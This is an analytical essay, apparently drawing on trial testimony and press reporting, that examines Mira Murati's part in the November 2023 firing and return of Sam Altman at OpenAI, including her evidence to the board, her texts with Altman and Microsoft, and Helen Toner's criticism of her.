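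- **The launch of ChatGPT.** Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, she testified, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things," but it convinced her that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Shivon Zilis, who was then on the board, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis has children with Musk and was a witness for his side, but her evidence on this point agrees with Toner's.
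- **The GPT-4 approvals.** Toner later learned that only one of the three enhancements Altman had described as approved had in fact passed the safety review.
- **The attempt to remove Toner.** McCauley needed no screenshots or informants to know whether she had said that Toner should go.

Field and Lopatto's coverage gives the startup fund as the primary reason for the firing and lists the complaints from Murati and Sutskever among several other reasons. Toner, however, said the directors described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause." A pattern does not depend on every example, so the directors could have rejected the Y Combinator and Stripe stories and still believed that Altman misled people.

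Of the six grievances that McCauley confirmed, only the one about GPT-4 Turbo, for which McCauley mentioned screenshots, clearly came through Murati. The directors may have needed help from inside the company to discover some of the others, such as the test in India, but that help did not necessarily come from Murati.

The memo's main contribution was therefore probably to show the directors that Altman's executives had the same trouble with him as they did. Once the chief scientist and the chief technology officer were both saying that they could not rely on what Altman told them, it was harder for a director to put the silence about ChatGPT down to haste, or the startup fund down to careless paperwork. This fits Toner's testimony that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own. McCauley went further, testifying that people in the company were copying Altman's behaviour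 and that this had produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit." She could hardly have based that claim about the whole staff on his dealings with the board alone.

Sutskever was already convinced that Altman should be fired, so he only had to persuade D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. They had asked him for proof before he wrote the memo, which suggests that they were already taking the idea seriously and wanted more than his word. Most of the proof he gave them came from Murati.

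## What Murati did after the board voted

On 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported from the trial. In Hagey's account, the directors phoned Murati that night while she was at a conference, told her they would fire Altman the next day and asked her to take over. She agreed. When she asked why they were firing him, they would not tell her. She also asked whether they had told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and they had not.

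Hagey puts the vote in the afternoon and the call in the evening. If that order is right, the directors voted before they knew whether Murati would take the job or whether she agreed with the decision.

The post was temporary, since the board had promised to search for a permanent chief executive. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Field does not say when Murati told the directors this. If she did so on Thursday night, they went ahead knowing her support was conditional. If she did so after the staff revolted, she was backing out of something she had already accepted. Murati's later account mentions no such condition at the start, which slightly favours the later date.

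### From interim chief to opponent of the board

On Friday Murati did roughly what the directors must have hoped she would. In a memo to staff, quoted by NDTV, she wrote that she had spoken to Nadella and to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and that both had "expressed their unwavering support." She called the moment a "crucial juncture" for the company and did not mention Altman by name. Nadella (2023) said publicly in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed "to Mira and the team."

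According to Hagey, Murati and the other executives then gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and threatened to leave together if it did neither. The directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. She was therefore demanding reasons that she had partly supplied, but she may not have known how heavily the directors had relied on her, and they had refused to explain the firing when she asked in private.

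Over the weekend she used her new position to rehire Altman, and told him by text that D'Angelo knew. Only the board could make him chief executive again, but rehiring him put her in open conflict with the people who had appointed her. She also posted a blue heart on X, which Fortune (2023) took as a sign of support for him. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the directors replaced her with Shear as she was trying to bring Altman back.

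### The texts with Altman

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours between Sunday and Monday. Altman asked her to "indicate directionally good or bad" because Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." Fortune noted that this exchange later inspired countless memes. Field puts it at around 2:30 on Monday morning. That is probably not San Francisco time, since Murati then described Shear's appointment as still to come, and the board appointed him on Sunday.

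Much of what she wrote that night reported what the directors thought. She said they did not want Altman to join their meeting. They were convinced he had to go and had taken her through "the issues with you and why you can't be ceo." They wanted someone else, not her, in charge that night. They did not want Altman's "hand on agi," and they "don't care if everyone quits."

None of this shows that Murati agreed with the board. The wording is also her paraphrase, written to Altman just after the board had fired him. If a director told her the board was prepared to lose staff, she could easily have thought the director didn't care.

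She said less about her own views. She thought the situation was very bad and that sending the employee letter "wouldn't matter." She called Shear "rando twitch guy." She clearly stated what she wanted in only one text, where she was "hoping Satya can help undo this." She had some reason to sound loyal to Altman, since he would be her boss again if he won. But her messages to Microsoft that weekend also suggest that she wanted the firing undone.

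The texts weaken one of Murati's later complaints, that the board had not been open about why it fired Altman. The board was never open with the staff about its reasons, and by Hagey's account it was not open with Murati on Thursday. But by the time of these texts, the directors had given her their reasons and she still wanted the decision reversed, so a lack of explanation cannot have been her only objection.

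They also show how closely she and Altman were working together. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept "a configuration," apparently some form of settlement, which he and Nadella had rejected. He wrote that they needed to "start preparing for plan b." He asked her whether it was time to send the board the employee letter, so he had at least some say in its timing. At one point he offered to "just walk away if that helps." Murati was telling him what the directors had said in a meeting they did not want him to attend. Whatever her reasons, the directors could fairly conclude that their interim chief executive was working for Altman.

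### Her messages to Microsoft and the employee letter

Murati also texted Nadella between 17 and 20 November, and she sent most of the messages in the exchange. In one she said she was "not putting [her] name on this." Field thinks she meant the board's Sunday statement, in which the directors said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

If Field is right, Murati refused to endorse a criticism similar to her own, since she later testified that Altman had been deceptive with her. But the statement also called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." She could have agreed with the directors about Altman's conduct and still rejected that claim.

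Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign." Scott asked, "For real this time?" She answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had "signed our petition." Not long before, she had told Altman that the letter would make no difference.

Her name was first on it, which does not prove that she organised it, since the signatories may have listed the most senior person first. But the word "our," and the fact that Altman asked her when to send it, suggest that she did more than sign.

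The letter accused the directors of having replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company." Field finds this odd, given Toner's testimony that Murati had been reluctant to serve. A simple explanation is that she was willing to run OpenAI while she negotiated Altman's return, but not on the board's behalf while it defended the firing. That would also explain why the directors wanted to replace her.

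Later on Monday morning, she asked Nadella to make a public statement supporting the OpenAI team. "It's very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon," she wrote, meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk. The message is some of the best evidence for her later explanation of her actions, because she wrote it privately during the crisis to someone who already wanted Altman back.

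### Toner's account

In her deposition, Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. She said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to it. Toner also thought Murati failed to grasp, perhaps on purpose, how much the decision's legitimacy depended on her support. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* listed the remark among the top quotes of the trial's first two weeks.

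Toner argues that Murati expected the directors to establish the board's legitimacy before she could support them, when her support would have established it. The staff did not know Toner or McCauley well and had no evidence to judge the decision by. If the chief technology officer had told them that she too had been unable to rely on what Altman said, they would have had a reason to take the directors seriously.

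The complaint about her silence is the strongest part of this. Hundreds of people signed a letter attacking the board without knowing that the first signatory had supplied much of its written evidence. Outsiders were looking elsewhere for an explanation. In a Sunday email to Nadella and other Microsoft executives, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott began by attributing the firing to Sutskever, who he wrote had been "increasingly at odds with his boss." Murati may have thought that her talks with the directors were confidential, and a public confession that weekend might have ended any chance of her working with Altman again. Those are reasons for saying nothing, but they do not really justify demanding that the board explain itself while she withheld the part she knew best.

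Calling Murati "passive" is less fair. Within about three days, she rehired Altman, lobbied Microsoft and helped with the letter. She was passive only in the sense that she did nothing for the board. The description of her as waiting to see which side would win fits her Friday memo, which took no side, but fits her texts with Altman less well. She told him she hoped to undo the decision when she thought the directors would not budge. Someone who only wanted to end up on the winning side would have been more careful about what she put in writing. However, Microsoft and most of the staff already supported Altman by then, so she was far from alone in backing him.

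Murati also probably could not have persuaded the staff to accept the firing. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on Friday, before she had taken a public position, and employees could lose a lot of money on their shares if the crisis dragged on. Even Sutskever's support for the firing had not won people over, though Murati's would probably have helped more because she managed far more of the company. Her backing might have given the directors a few more days, but Toner's claim that Murati "was the wind" is stronger than the evidence supports.

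### Murati's explanation

Murati testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that she pressed directors to justify his removal more fully, Khaleej Times reported. She said that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she was worried about "the company completely blowing up." Field and Lopatto report that she also criticized the directors because they "had not followed a process that could be trusted."

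She gave a longer version on 4 June 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. According to the transcript, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she said that the board had asked her for feedback and that she stood by what she told them. She said the directors then made their decision and asked her to become interim chief executive, which she did. When she realised that the decision was "potentially catastrophic for the company," she felt she had to act quickly. She said that it looked chaotic from the outside, but that she had been "very clear" at each point about what to do because she cared most about the mission, the team and continuity.

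Chang read Toner's remark about the wind to Murati and asked her what would have happened if she had not acted. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," Murati said. She did not respond to Toner's remark. Asked later whether people should trust Altman, she said that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* called this sidestepping the question.

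The danger she described was real. According to Field and Lopatto, Nadella testified that the crisis began as "a bunch of people leaving" and turned into talk of starting a new company, which worried him enough that he tried to bring Altman and Brockman to Microsoft instead. Sutskever changed sides because he also feared that OpenAI would not survive. But in Murati's account, the threatened collapse is something that happened to her. By Monday the main threat to OpenAI was that nearly all its staff would leave for Microsoft, and she had put her name at the top of the letter threatening this. Signing may still have been the quickest way to force a settlement and keep the company together, but it also made collapse more likely if the directors refused to give in.

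She did admit one regret to Chang, which was that in hindsight she would have "paused more on understanding the transition plan," because there turned out not to be one. This is a significant concession, since the directors had asked her to run that transition and Thursday night was the best time to find out what they had in mind. By Hagey's account, she asked good questions, got poor answers and took the job anyway. Turning it down might not have stopped the directors, who had already voted, but it would have warned them that their plan depended on someone who had not agreed to it.

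### Criticising Altman and wanting him back

Murati could think that Altman managed badly and still think that firing him would be a mistake. Her 2022 document had asked him to change, not to leave. She says that she backed his return because she thought the alternative was the end of the company. For that, she only had to prefer him to Shear and a mass resignation, even if she thought he had not improved. She testified that the problems continued after he came back. According to Field and Lopatto, she said that the "big themes" were that he put off decisions or avoided controversial ones altogether, and that he told people what they wanted to hear. This testimony makes her explanation more believable, because her unchanged complaints would be hard to reconcile with renewed faith in him.

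It is harder to accept that she had wanted Altman to stay all along. She accused him of deceiving her, which goes beyond ordinary bad management, and Sutskever testified that the two of them had discussed removing him. The night before the firing, she agreed to take his place. She could still have opposed the firing from the start, but the evidence fits at least as well with her being undecided on Thursday and making up her mind once she saw the reaction. In that case, Toner would be partly right about the timing, and Murati's fear for the company would be no less sincere.

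### What the directors should have settled with her

The directors seem to have assumed that Murati would support Altman's removal because she had given them such damaging information about him. Hagey reports that they had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent successor. Before voting, they should have asked her directly whether she thought Altman should go and whether she would say so to the company.

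The board waited to ask Murati because it wanted secrecy. If she had disagreed, she might have warned Altman, who could then have tried to stop the vote. But the board called her the night before the announcement, so it was already trusting her not to tell him for most of a day. Asking her a few hours earlier would have added little risk, and if she had refused, the board would have learned that it was not ready.

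The directors also needed Murati's permission to use what she had told them. While they felt bound to protect her as a source, they could not give the staff some of their best evidence, and she could join the staff in demanding it. A prior agreement about what she would say, or what they could say about her, would have dealt with both problems. If she had refused, the directors could have looked for evidence they could share, for instance by interviewing the colleagues Sutskever had named.

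The other obvious gap in the directors' preparation was Microsoft, whose views they had not sought. They also left themselves no time to win Nadella over before the news came out. Murati's question about Nadella on Thursday night shows she saw at once how much depended on him.

The directors also had no good alternative if Murati turned against them. During the five days, they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that this was worth considering "among our set of difficult options," according to Field and Lopatto. The directors instead chose Shear, who had never worked at OpenAI and had to take over from an interim chief the staff already knew.
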